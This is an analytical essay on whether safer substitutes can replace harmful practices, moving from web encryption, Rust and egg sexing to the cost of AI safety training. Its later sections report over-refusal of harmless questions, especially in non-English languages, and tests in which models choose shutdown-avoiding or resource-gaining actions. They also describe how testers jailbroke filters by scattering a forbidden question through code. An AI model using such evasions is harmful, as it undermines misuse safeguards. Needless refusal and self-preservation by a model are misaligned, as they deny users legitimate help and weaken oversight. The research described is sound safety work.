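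Aghion and colleagues tested this on the patents of 7,060 firms in 25 countries, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They measured each firm's exposure to green attitudes using surveys in which people said whether they would accept higher taxes or prices to protect the environment, weighting each country by how many patents the firm had filed there in earlier decades. When that exposure rose by one standard deviation, a firm's clean patents grew about 16% more than its dirty ones, and 20% more under stronger competition. A realistic increase in both green attitudes and competition would boost clean invention as much as a 17% worldwide rise in fuel prices, and nearly all of that effect would come from attitudes.

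As noted earlier, competition limits how much a scrupulous firm's owners can sacrifice (w in the adoption condition), but it also makes firms pursue the extra sales (b) that principled customers offer.

The same data show that green customers can influence what firms invent, but that their values played only a small part in the 2000s. Clean patents' share rose by about 35 percentage points while environmental concern fell in most of the countries. Changes in values and competition together reduced the share by about one point. Rising fuel prices explain most of the increase, and stricter environmental policy explains nearly all the rest. In a check that examined each firm country by country, the direct effect of values on the balance between clean and dirty patents was too small to distinguish from zero, although the combined effect with competition remained.

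### When values and technology change together

The car study takes attitudes as given. In the model in *The Political Economics of Green Transitions* (Besley and Persson, 2022), attitudes respond to what is on sale. People are more likely to adopt green values, or pass them on to their children, if they can live by them comfortably. Firms switch to green production if they expect enough green customers, so each change encourages the other.

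The share of green consumers, μ, grows when δ₀ + δ₁μ is positive and shrinks when it is negative (these deltas are unrelated to the one in the car study). Without government help, δ₀ is negative because green goods cost more to make. The term δ₁μ reflects how green consumers and firms encourage each other. If δ₀ is −0.3 and δ₁ is 1, the share grows only when it is above 30%, so it falls towards zero in a country that starts at 25% and rises towards 100% in one that starts at 35%.

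The country at 25% could get past the 30% threshold in two ways. Campaigners could win over more people, or engineers could make green production cheaper. If cheaper production raised δ₀ to −0.2, the threshold would fall to 20% and the existing 25% would be enough. A sufficiently high tax on polluting goods can remove the threshold, but Besley and Persson point out that politicians can't bind their successors and that well-organised polluting firms can lobby the tax down.

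Jaakkola, van der Ploeg and Venables (2023) observe that carbon pricing is unpopular when most people live in draughty buildings, so each improvement to the housing stock should also make the next carbon tax easier to pass.

The threshold comes from the model, and nobody has measured it in a real country. The evidence that values respond to convenience is also mixed. Environmental concern fell during the 2000s as clean technology was spreading quickly, and British hostility to the slave trade grew while the trade was at its most valuable. Perhaps the theory works better for ordinary shoppers than for movements whose members expect to make sacrifices for their beliefs.

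### Persuading some people to pay for everyone

Solar power shows how persuasion can work without reaching the people who do the harm. German voters and bill-payers agreed to buy panels at a very high price. Costs then fell, including for power companies in Texas and Rajasthan whose owners may have no interest in the climate. In the adoption condition, some people's willingness to pay reduced k for everyone else.

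The Salvation Army's supporters had done something that looks similar when they bought matches at three times the normal price. Their money paid for decent wages in one factory but did not make safe matches cheaper for any other manufacturer, so the benefit ended when they stopped buying. Paying for a substitute spreads it only if manufacturers learn to make it more cheaply as they produce it, and others can use what they learn. DuPont and its rivals kept control of their knowledge because the governments that met in London in 1990 refused to make companies license the new chemicals. Rich countries instead set up a fund to help poorer ones give up CFCs.

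Fewer people need persuading if the substitute can become good enough. In a version of their model with two groups of countries, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in the rich North alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Otherwise, the South has to be persuaded or compelled as well.

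## Can reformers build a winning substitute on purpose?

AI safety researchers are deliberately trying to build a safer substitute, unlike the inventors of kerosene, who weren't trying to spare whales. Other reformers have tried this with mixed results. Free encryption for websites and a programming language that rules out a dangerous kind of error have both succeeded on a large scale. Meat substitutes have barely affected meat sales, and machines that identify male chicks before they hatch have spread mainly where a law or an industry agreement required them.

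### Free certificates for the web

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone who controls part of the network can read or change the page. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file confirming that an encryption key belongs to that site. Organisations that browsers trust, called certificate authorities, issue these certificates.

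Certificates used to be expensive and time-consuming. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's Encrypt* that in mid-2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one site name, and $766 for one covering all its subdomains. Administrators often spent over an hour installing a certificate, and had to do it again every year or so. A 2013 survey found that they had configured only 45% of certificates correctly. Encryption needed hardly any extra computing power, so nearly all the extra cost of encrypting a site came from fees and administrators' work.

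Site owners got little in return for adopting HTTPS, because the danger of going without it fell mostly on their visitors. In a talk on this period, Let's Encrypt (2025) recalled that people weren't convinced HTTPS was necessary.

In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, began working on a free, automatic certificate authority. A group at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, separately began the same work that year. The two groups began working together in 2013, set up a nonprofit called the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), and opened their certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, to the public in December 2015.

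A program on the website's server requests a certificate from Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt sends back a challenge, usually to publish a particular file at the site's address, which only somebody in control of the site should be able to do. Once Let's Encrypt has found the file, it issues the certificate, and the program can install it and renew it later. No employee takes part. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal.

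Aas and colleagues think the service succeeded because it was both free and automatic, two features that depended on each other. An authority that charges nothing can't pay people to check millions of applications, and a program can't easily renew a certificate if somebody has to pay a bill each time. An earlier company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011 but charged to cancel them. This became a problem when the Heartbleed security flaw forced many sites to replace their certificates at once.

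Automation also let hosting companies, rather than individual site owners, decide whether to use HTTPS. About 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many could then turn on HTTPS for all their customers without asking them to do anything. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined.

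### How much did Let's Encrypt change?

Use of HTTPS at least doubled, though the figures vary with the browser and the method of counting. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that its share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG (2025) uses Firefox data and reports a worldwide rise from below 30% to about 80%, with the United States close to 95%. ISRG's director gives a starting point of 39% in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), and adds that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit.

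That modesty is justified, because Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.7% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version in September 2019. Most browsing goes to a small number of popular sites, which mostly bought their certificates elsewhere. Many large companies could easily afford one, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance had given them a reason to encrypt. So Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS to a huge number of small sites, but it can't directly explain most of the rise in encrypted page loads.

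Its indirect effect may have been larger. Warning people away from unencrypted sites hurts the sites' owners, and browser makers would have found this hard to defend while a certificate cost $178. Once every public site could get one free, they had less reason to avoid such warnings. In 2018 Chrome began to label all HTTP pages "Not Secure".

Even so, growth in HTTPS use in Chrome had largely stopped by about 2020. When Google's engineers contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic, they found that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them but "simply has not received attention". The cost gap was small, but the companies, like the makers of white phosphorus matches, had almost nothing to gain by switching.

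Chrome therefore changed its default in October 2026, and now asks users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). The old label was easy to miss, and it appeared only after the browser had exposed the user's data. In an earlier trial of the new default, the typical user saw less than one warning a week. Google applied the strict rule only where the substitute was available, so it exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, whose owners still can't easily get a certificate.

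Browser makers can do this because a website loses much of its audience if Chrome won't open it normally. They have the same power over certificate authorities and can use it without legislation. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities that use a common type of signing key. Sites that depend on those authorities will need new certificates, and visitors to sites that haven't switched will see a full-page warning.

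Fraudsters can also get free certificates, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. Users who took the browser's padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy were easier to fool. Browser makers responded by putting less emphasis on the padlock and more on warnings about HTTP.

### A language that prevents memory errors

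In older languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker who finds such a mistake can sometimes use it to take over the device. Mozilla sponsored a newer language, Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015. Its compiler checks for these errors before the program runs and rejects most code that contains them.

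Other languages, such as Java, had prevented memory errors for decades, but they didn't give programmers the low-level control that parts of an operating system need. Rust gives them that control, so it was the first widely used substitute for C++ for those parts.

Google's Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code in about 2019. Memory errors caused 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share didn't shrink just because other problems became more common. Google expected 36 memory vulnerabilities in all of 2024.

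Surprisingly, Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Engineers find and fix vulnerabilities over time, so code becomes safer as it ages. If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, the density of vulnerabilities in code that is t years old is

density = d₀·e^(−t/λ)

where d₀ is the density in new code. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Estimates from a wider range of software give a factor of 3.4. Most of the danger therefore lies in whatever programmers have written recently, and a team can remove much of it by changing only how they write the next program.

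Rust's effect on development speed matters more for the comparison with AI. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. By this evidence, new code takes less work to develop in Rust than in C++.

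Nobody assigned projects to languages at random in this comparison, so teams may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it. The figures also leave out the cost of training people and connecting Rust to older code. Vander Stoep suspects that review times improved between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience, which implies that the early years were less favourable to Rust. Another of Google's comparisons is weaker. Engineers have found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One bug is too few for a reliable rate, and people have had much longer to search the older code.

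Google had spent years on other defences: patching errors after finding them, adding checks that made attacks harder, and running automated tests to find errors before attackers did. These helped, but many slowed the software down or took up engineers' time, so security conflicted with a product team's other goals. The AI equivalent of Rust would be a training method that made a model both safer and more useful, whereas a filter added to a finished model is more like Google's earlier defences.

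Android's managers also had a good reason to look for something better, because Google both chooses the language and pays to fix the errors. Much of the harm already appeared in its own budget, as the cost of phossy jaw did for the French match monopoly. Rust has spread less where nobody both chooses the language and pays for the errors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in 2024 the White House urged the whole industry to adopt memory-safe languages. That same year, American agencies found that more than half of critical open-source projects used languages without this protection. Those projects often depend on a few volunteers, who would have to do the work of switching while other people got most of the benefits.

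### Why cheaper imitation meat may not be enough

Makers of meat substitutes have a much harder job. They have to persuade ordinary shoppers to eat something different, whereas few people know or care which programming language their phone's software uses.

Plant-based meat sold well in its early years, when Beyond Meat and Impossible Foods burgers reached supermarkets and fast-food chains, but sales then declined. Beyond Meat's revenue fell from $465 million in 2021 to $326 million in 2024. American shops sold about $1.2 billion of plant-based meat and seafood in 2024, around 1% of their total meat sales. These products cost roughly 80% more per pound than their animal equivalents.

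Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, is further behind. Singapore approved the first product in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but companies have sold so little that it hardly has a market price to compare. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and several other states have done the same. In the adoption condition, these bans count as a penalty on the substitute.

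Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat*, a review last updated in 2023, concludes that most people would probably go on eating mainly animal meat even if plant-based meat matched it on price, taste and convenience. The review examines a strong version of the view, held by many supporters, that the problem will go away once the price falls and the taste improves.

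A 2020 survey experiment by Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk supports the same conclusion. They asked Americans to choose between burgers at equal prices, and of those who chose one, 72% took beef, 23% took one of two plant-based burgers and 5% took cultivated meat. Respondents could only imagine the taste, so a better product might do better in real life. But 23% is far above the present share of sales, which suggests that price and quality hold the substitute back, even if removing those obstacles wouldn't end demand for meat.

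People have other reasons to prefer meat. Faunalytics' *When Is Vegan Meat Preferable To Animal Meat?*, a summary of the same review, mentions personal attachment to meat and the belief that substitutes are unhealthy or unnatural. It also covers the possibility that plant-based meat won't displace animal meat, since people who buy it may eat both. Peacock, who wrote the review, later published an expanded version in the journal *Appetite*. It found that studies disagreed about how cheaper substitutes affect meat sales, and some estimates suggested that sales might rise.

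Evidence from actual shops is somewhat more hopeful. In October 2023 the supermarket Lidl cut the prices of most of its own-brand vegan products in Germany to match the animal versions, and it later reported that their sales had risen by more than 30%. That is a large response, but it started from a small share of the market, and sales of the substitute don't show how much less meat customers bought.

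Some advocates object that hardly anybody believes the strong version. They think a good price and taste are necessary for a large shift but not enough to cause it. This view is more plausible, and it implies that advertising, school menus and public opinion also matter a good deal.

### Finding male chicks before they hatch

Male chicks from egg-laying breeds can't lay eggs, and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries therefore kill roughly 7 billion of them a year worldwide on their first day, usually by gassing or grinding them.

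A hatchery can avoid this by identifying and removing eggs that contain males during the 21 days of incubation. One method shines light through the shell around day 13 to detect the colour of the embryo's first feathers, which works for brown breeds, whose males and females differ in colour. Another uses an MRI scanner around day 12. A third draws a drop of fluid through a tiny hole around day 9 and tests it for hormones, DNA or other chemical signs of sex. The hatchery then destroys the male eggs, often turning them into animal feed, and returns the female eggs to the incubator.

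Sexing adds roughly €1 to €4 to the cost of each hen, depending on the method. A hen lays more than 300 eggs in a normal working life, so the added cost is between a third of a cent and just over a cent per egg. As with the safer match, this is only a few per cent of the price, but a hatchery's rivals may not be paying it.

German law followed the technology unusually closely. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that a hatchery's economic interest did not justify killing male chicks under the country's animal welfare law, but it let hatcheries continue until a method of sexing eggs was ready. Parliament then banned the killing from the beginning of 2022, and France followed a year later, with exceptions. German supermarkets also asked for eggs from hens whose brothers had not been killed, which gave Dutch hatcheries a reason to buy egg-sexing machines even though the Netherlands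 had no ban.

By early 2025, more than a quarter of the European Union's laying hens came from sexed eggs. Producers in Norway and Switzerland also began adopting the technology without a national ban on killing chicks. Both countries have only a few hatcheries, which makes it easier for the industry to act together and share the cost.

American producers moved much more slowly. Their trade association promised in 2016 to end chick culling by 2020, or as soon as an alternative was available and "economically feasible". No American hatchery used a sexing machine until December 2024. No federal law required the change, and only a few brands were willing to charge customers for the added cost.

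Under a ban, hatcheries can lose business to countries where killing chicks is still legal. German hatcheries lost some business this way. The supermarkets' rules could limit the losses for boxed eggs, but not for the eggs in imported cakes and pasta.

### What the successful attempts had in common

| Substitute | Cost gap | Who decides | Default or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Near zero since 2015 | Site owners and hosting companies | Browser warnings, then a browser default |
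| Rust in Android | Negative for new code | One company's engineers and managers | Google's priority for new code |
| Plant-based meat | Roughly 80% on price in the US, and often taste as well | Every shopper, at every meal | None, and some US states ban cultivated meat |
| Egg sexing | €1–4 per hen | Hatcheries and large egg buyers | Bans in Germany and France, industry agreements elsewhere |

A small difference in cost between the substitute and the original helped in every case, but it doesn't explain why the results differed. Egg sexing costs very little per egg and still made almost no progress in the United States, and web encryption stalled even when it cost almost nothing. In both cases, the producers who hadn't switched had no strong reason to do so until someone with power over them gave them one. Rust needed less outside pressure because Google was already paying for the errors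 that Rust prevents.

The number of people who had to decide also mattered. A few browser makers and hosting companies could move most of the web to encryption, and a handful of hatcheries supply a whole country. Nobody can make that choice for people who eat meat, although a canteen or a fast-food chain can change its default option. Web users and egg buyers also got almost exactly what they had before, because an encrypted page looks the same and an egg from a sexed hen tastes the same. Displacement is then close to 1, since each page loads either with encryption or without it, whereas someone who buys a vegan sausage can still buy a pork one.

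AI is closer to web encryption than to meat in that a small number of developers decide how to train the most capable models. But users will notice if a safer model refuses more requests or does worse work, just as shoppers notice a worse burger.

### Does it matter if nobody's values change?

A substitute can end an immoral practice without convincing anyone that it was immoral. The 2022 forum essay *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming with alternative protein?* argues that this could be a serious loss, because humanity probably has only one chance to give up factory farming for moral reasons and would lose it if cheap substitutes ended the practice first. A ban passed afterwards would require no sacrifice, and might lead people to overestimate their moral progress.

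The essay notes that cars replaced most working horses, but people still ride and race horses for entertainment and still believe they may breed animals for whatever use they like. In the same way, a cheap vegan burger does nothing for animals farmed for fur or used in experiments. It wouldn't prevent some future industry from farming insects by the billion to make computer parts, or from mistreating digital minds, if those can suffer. Advocates for the next group of victims would see how large an incentive it had taken to help the last one.

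In the comments, Tobias accepted that ending factory farming and changing attitudes to animals are different goals, but asked why attitudes couldn't change later. People who no longer eat animals can admit that animals matter without condemning what they eat. Tejas argued similarly that many people fit their views on animals to what they already eat, so advocacy should become easier once substitutes have replaced most meat. Tejas doubted that winning sympathy for horses had been any easier while everybody still depended on them. Another reader thought the original argument, taken to its conclusion, would imply that we should never help anyone except by moral reasoning.

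These replies changed the author's mind. The essay now recommends speeding up the substitutes and then campaigning hard on moral grounds once consumption of animal products has fallen to about a fifth of its present level.

Historical cases support the original worry more than the comments do. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps without turning people against whaling, and customers accepted whale oil when it returned in margarine. But persuasion doesn't always change what people buy, either. The British public bought slave-grown sugar after petitioning against slavery.

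The German court's ruling on chicks suggests that people needn't choose between technical substitutes and moral persuasion. The court first held that saving money doesn't justify the killing, and used the lack of a substitute only to decide how long hatcheries could continue. The same principle applies to other animals for which nobody has invented a machine, although courts and legislators would still have to be willing to use it.

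Even if today's AI dangers have a cheap remedy, later ones may not. A developer that adopts a safer training method because it also saves money has not shown whether it would accept a loss for the sake of safety. If the next problem can be solved only by delaying a profitable model, the developer will need a motive other than saving money.

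## How much does safety cost an AI developer?

A developer needs a motive other than money only if the safer system costs more, does less or arrives later. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks, and their results vary widely. One kind of training made AI models both safer and more popular with users. In an experiment published in 2025, another kind roughly halved a model's scores on maths and science tests.

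### Money, performance and delay

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls a system cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run as its rivals, performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well, and date-competitive if developers can build it about as soon. A safe system that matches its rivals on two of these may still lose to them because it falls short on the third.

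Whether delay, price or capability matters most depends on the competition. Kokotajlo imagines an AI system that improves so fast after reaching a certain level that its owners gain control of the future. A rival project building something twice as capable at half the price would lose if it finished 100 days later. If AI spreads through the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of price and ability win. In a long struggle between powerful political factions, having the most capable AI advisers would matter much more than having cheap ones.

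The same safety method could therefore put a developer at a small disadvantage in one setting and a severe one in another. One of Kokotajlo's examples is AI systems designed to avoid having a big effect on the world. They might compete well enough in an ordinary economy, but they would make poor advisers to world leaders, whose job requires having a big effect.

Researchers have mostly measured lost performance, which is the easiest of the three to test. They give a model the same tests before and after safety training and subtract:

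safety tax = score before − score after

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's score on tests of general ability. A model that falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4, and one that rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses nearly the same definition but counts a tax only when the score falls.

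The formula leaves out delay, but delay can be roughly converted into lost performance because rivals keep improving. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the Chinese company's newest model scored 61.2% on an in-house test of long coding tasks in October 2026, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3, which government testers had examined in July. That is a gain of about 5 points in three or four months. A developer that held a model back for that long would fall about as far behind as one whose safety training lowered its score on the same test by 5 points. This estimate is crude because progress is uneven, but it shows why a delay can set a developer back even when it costs little money. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) because of the hacking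 risk.

### Training that users preferred

Early large language models learned to predict the next word in a text, not to help users. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the second model would rank highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

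The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training also made the models safer in some ways. They made up information about half as often when answering from a supplied text, and produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful. For the largest model, the extra training used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training, excluding the contractors' pay.

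The new training still lowered the models' scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training.

The size of the model also mattered. Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, used human feedback to train models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse at a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples, and about as well as before on tests with them.

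OpenAI trained ChatGPT by almost the same method and released it in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. In the adoption condition, human feedback had a small k and a very large b, so developers needed no moral argument to copy it.

But users mostly wanted the part of this training that made the model follow instructions. Following instructions makes a model safer only when the instructions are harmless. Ouyang and colleagues found that when someone asked the trained model for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Bai and colleagues, who also trained their models to avoid harm, found that this aim conflicted with helpfulness, since a model can avoid most harm by refusing to answer.

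### When learning to refuse makes a model worse at maths

Newer *reasoning models* write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples. They tried two sets of examples. In SafeChain, each refusal followed a long piece of reasoning, while in DirectRefusal it followed a short, fixed one.

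| Model | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score, a loss called the safety tax, by 7 points with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than it had before it was trained to reason. The safety training cost little money, because each run took no more than fifteen minutes on eight chips.

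One of the three reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so part of the fall could be chance. But the score on a set of 500 maths problems also fell, from 91.6% to 48.8% with DirectRefusal, which is far too much for chance. More likely, the short, fixed reasoning taught the model to stop thinking early. A commercial developer would probably notice this and mix ordinary maths problems into the training. Huang and colleagues say their procedure simplifies how companies produce such models, so the 31 points show how badly safety training can go rather than how much accuracy is normally lost.

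Safety training that lowers a model's accuracy also doesn't reliably make it safer. A second model lost 8 points on a science test after SafeChain training, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The SafeChain examples came from a close relative of this third model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written. Their idea of harm is also broad, and the example they use to show how the models respond is a request for the "f word" in Spanish.

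### Can developers avoid the loss?

Sun and colleagues try to prevent safety training from overwriting other abilities. During training, a computer repeatedly works out the direction in which to adjust the parameters, called the gradient, and takes a small step that way. Sun and colleagues first measure which directions affect general abilities such as coding, using a small set of examples. They then remove those directions from each safety step:

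new step = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient and U contains the directions to protect. For example, if a model had two parameters, g was (3, 4), and coding depended on the first parameter, the new step would be (0, 4). The model learns a little less about safety from each step, but its coding ability barely changes as long as the steps are small.

Across tests of safety and ability, the usual training improved a 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 34% over its starting point, and the method improved it by 43%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average gain rose from 20% to 33%. Because these averages combine safety with ability, they could rise even if ability fell, so they don't show that safety training no longer reduces ability.

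*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of reasoning about safety, picks training problems of moderate difficulty, and rewards the model for answers that can be checked. An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that the methods available at the time reduced the safety tax but left a slight loss.

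Developers can also start earlier, during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models pick up bad behaviour from stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave one of them extra documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well.

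The models then read descriptions of situations and chose between two actions, one of which might tempt a system that wanted to avoid being shut down or to gain resources. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31%. The extra documents covered the same situations as these questions, so the model might have learned the answers. But on questions taken from textbooks, which the documents hadn't covered, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%.

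Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 points. Tice and colleagues consider this minimal, though it could matter to a company that leads its rivals by less. They also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of the base model's training, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain a model from scratch. The main doubt is whether a small model's choice between two written options predicts what a much more capable model would do. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) raise wider doubts about whether safety tests measure safety at all.

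### Users who lose more

An average can also hide large differences between users. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four models with versions whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. They asked both versions harmless questions that sounded dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. To measure how much helpfulness was lost to safety, they counted how often the judge preferred the version without the refusal mechanism.

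Speakers of other languages generally lost more usefulness from safety training than English speakers did, and many also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Chinese users got about as much protection as English users but lost more usefulness on most of the models. Some non-English users seemed to lose less with the model Qwen3, but only because its safety training often failed to work in their languages.

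Refusals explained only part of the loss. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often in other languages than in English, yet the gap in usefulness remained. Their answers were often less practical and covered less. A developer would miss this if it counted only refusals or tested only in English.

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about life and values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries and counted the refusals. Models with full instruction training refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of ordinary ones. They call this 11.5-point difference the safety tax. It was 37.6 points for one Arabic-language model and almost zero for OpenAI's GPT-5, which also gave the most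 accurate answers to the sensitive questions. The number of parameters did not predict the difference, so Zahraei and colleagues attribute it to how developers train their models. This kind of over-refusal looks more like a fault that developers can fix than an unavoidable result of making models safer.

### The price of a misuse filter

Developers can filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The filters are separate AI models, trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

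The first prototype of the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) resisted jailbreaks but refused far too many harmless questions. In automated tests, a model with a later, more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*.

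A year later, the cost was much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can check all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of that traffic to a filter that needs more computation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

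The new filters need 3.5% as much extra computing as the old ones. If the old filters added 23.7%, the new ones add about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year answering users, filtering costs would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

The new system blocked 0.05% of real requests, or one in 2,000. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older filters, it blocked only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than the earlier figure of 0.38% suggests. Most of the progress was in reducing the computation required. Robustness also improved. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older filters.

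This is the best measurement of a safety tax in a commercial product, because the refusal figures come from a month of real traffic. It covers the cost of running the filter, but not the researchers' salaries or the more than 1,700 hours of attempted break-ins. The cost is also low partly because Anthropic's researchers redesigned the prototype until the company could afford to deploy it. Safeguards that stay expensive are less likely to reach customers, so figures like these rarely exist for them.

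### Reserving expensive safeguards for risky tasks

The usual objection to an expensive safeguard is that a rival without it will charge less. This assumes that the developer applies the safeguard to everything. If it applies only to a share f of the system's actions, and makes each of those m times as expensive, then

total cost = 1 + f(m − 1)

where 1 is the cost without the safeguard. If 1% of actions cost 20 times as much, the total is 1 + 0.01 × 19 = 1.19, an increase of 19%. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, the increase is about 10%. For that money, a developer could have several models check each risky action, or hand it to a slower model that people have tested much more thoroughly.

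The risky 1% of actions is hard to identify. Suppose an automatic sorter catches 95% of the risky actions but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It sends 5.9% of all actions to the expensive treatment, and costs rise by 112%, compared with 19% with perfect sorting. If it still catches 95% of the risky actions but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, costs rise by about 20%.

Attackers will also try to make risky requests look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could get past the older filters by scattering the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asking the model to put them together.

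A developer could rely less on the sorter by limiting dangerous steps to a few places in its work. Companies already handle money this way. They let a few employees make payments from the company's bank account, and everyone else has to ask them. An AI developer could similarly let only one closely checked system change the training of its next model. This wouldn't help if the harm came from thousands of small decisions, none of which looked dangerous.

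Competition also affects how a developer can charge for safety. The 19% is an average over all customers. If the developer charges each customer for the safeguards on their own tasks, those with risky tasks face a price 20 times higher, and a careless rival could win them over. Spreading the cost over everyone avoids this but raises every customer's price by 19%. Charging for safeguards works best when the customer would bear the harm from a mistake. For example, a bank moving its records to a new system may gladly pay for extra checks.

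### Removing a skill on purpose

Developers sometimes want a model to be worse at a particular skill. Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Because anyone could download the weights once they were released, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the decision amid growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks.

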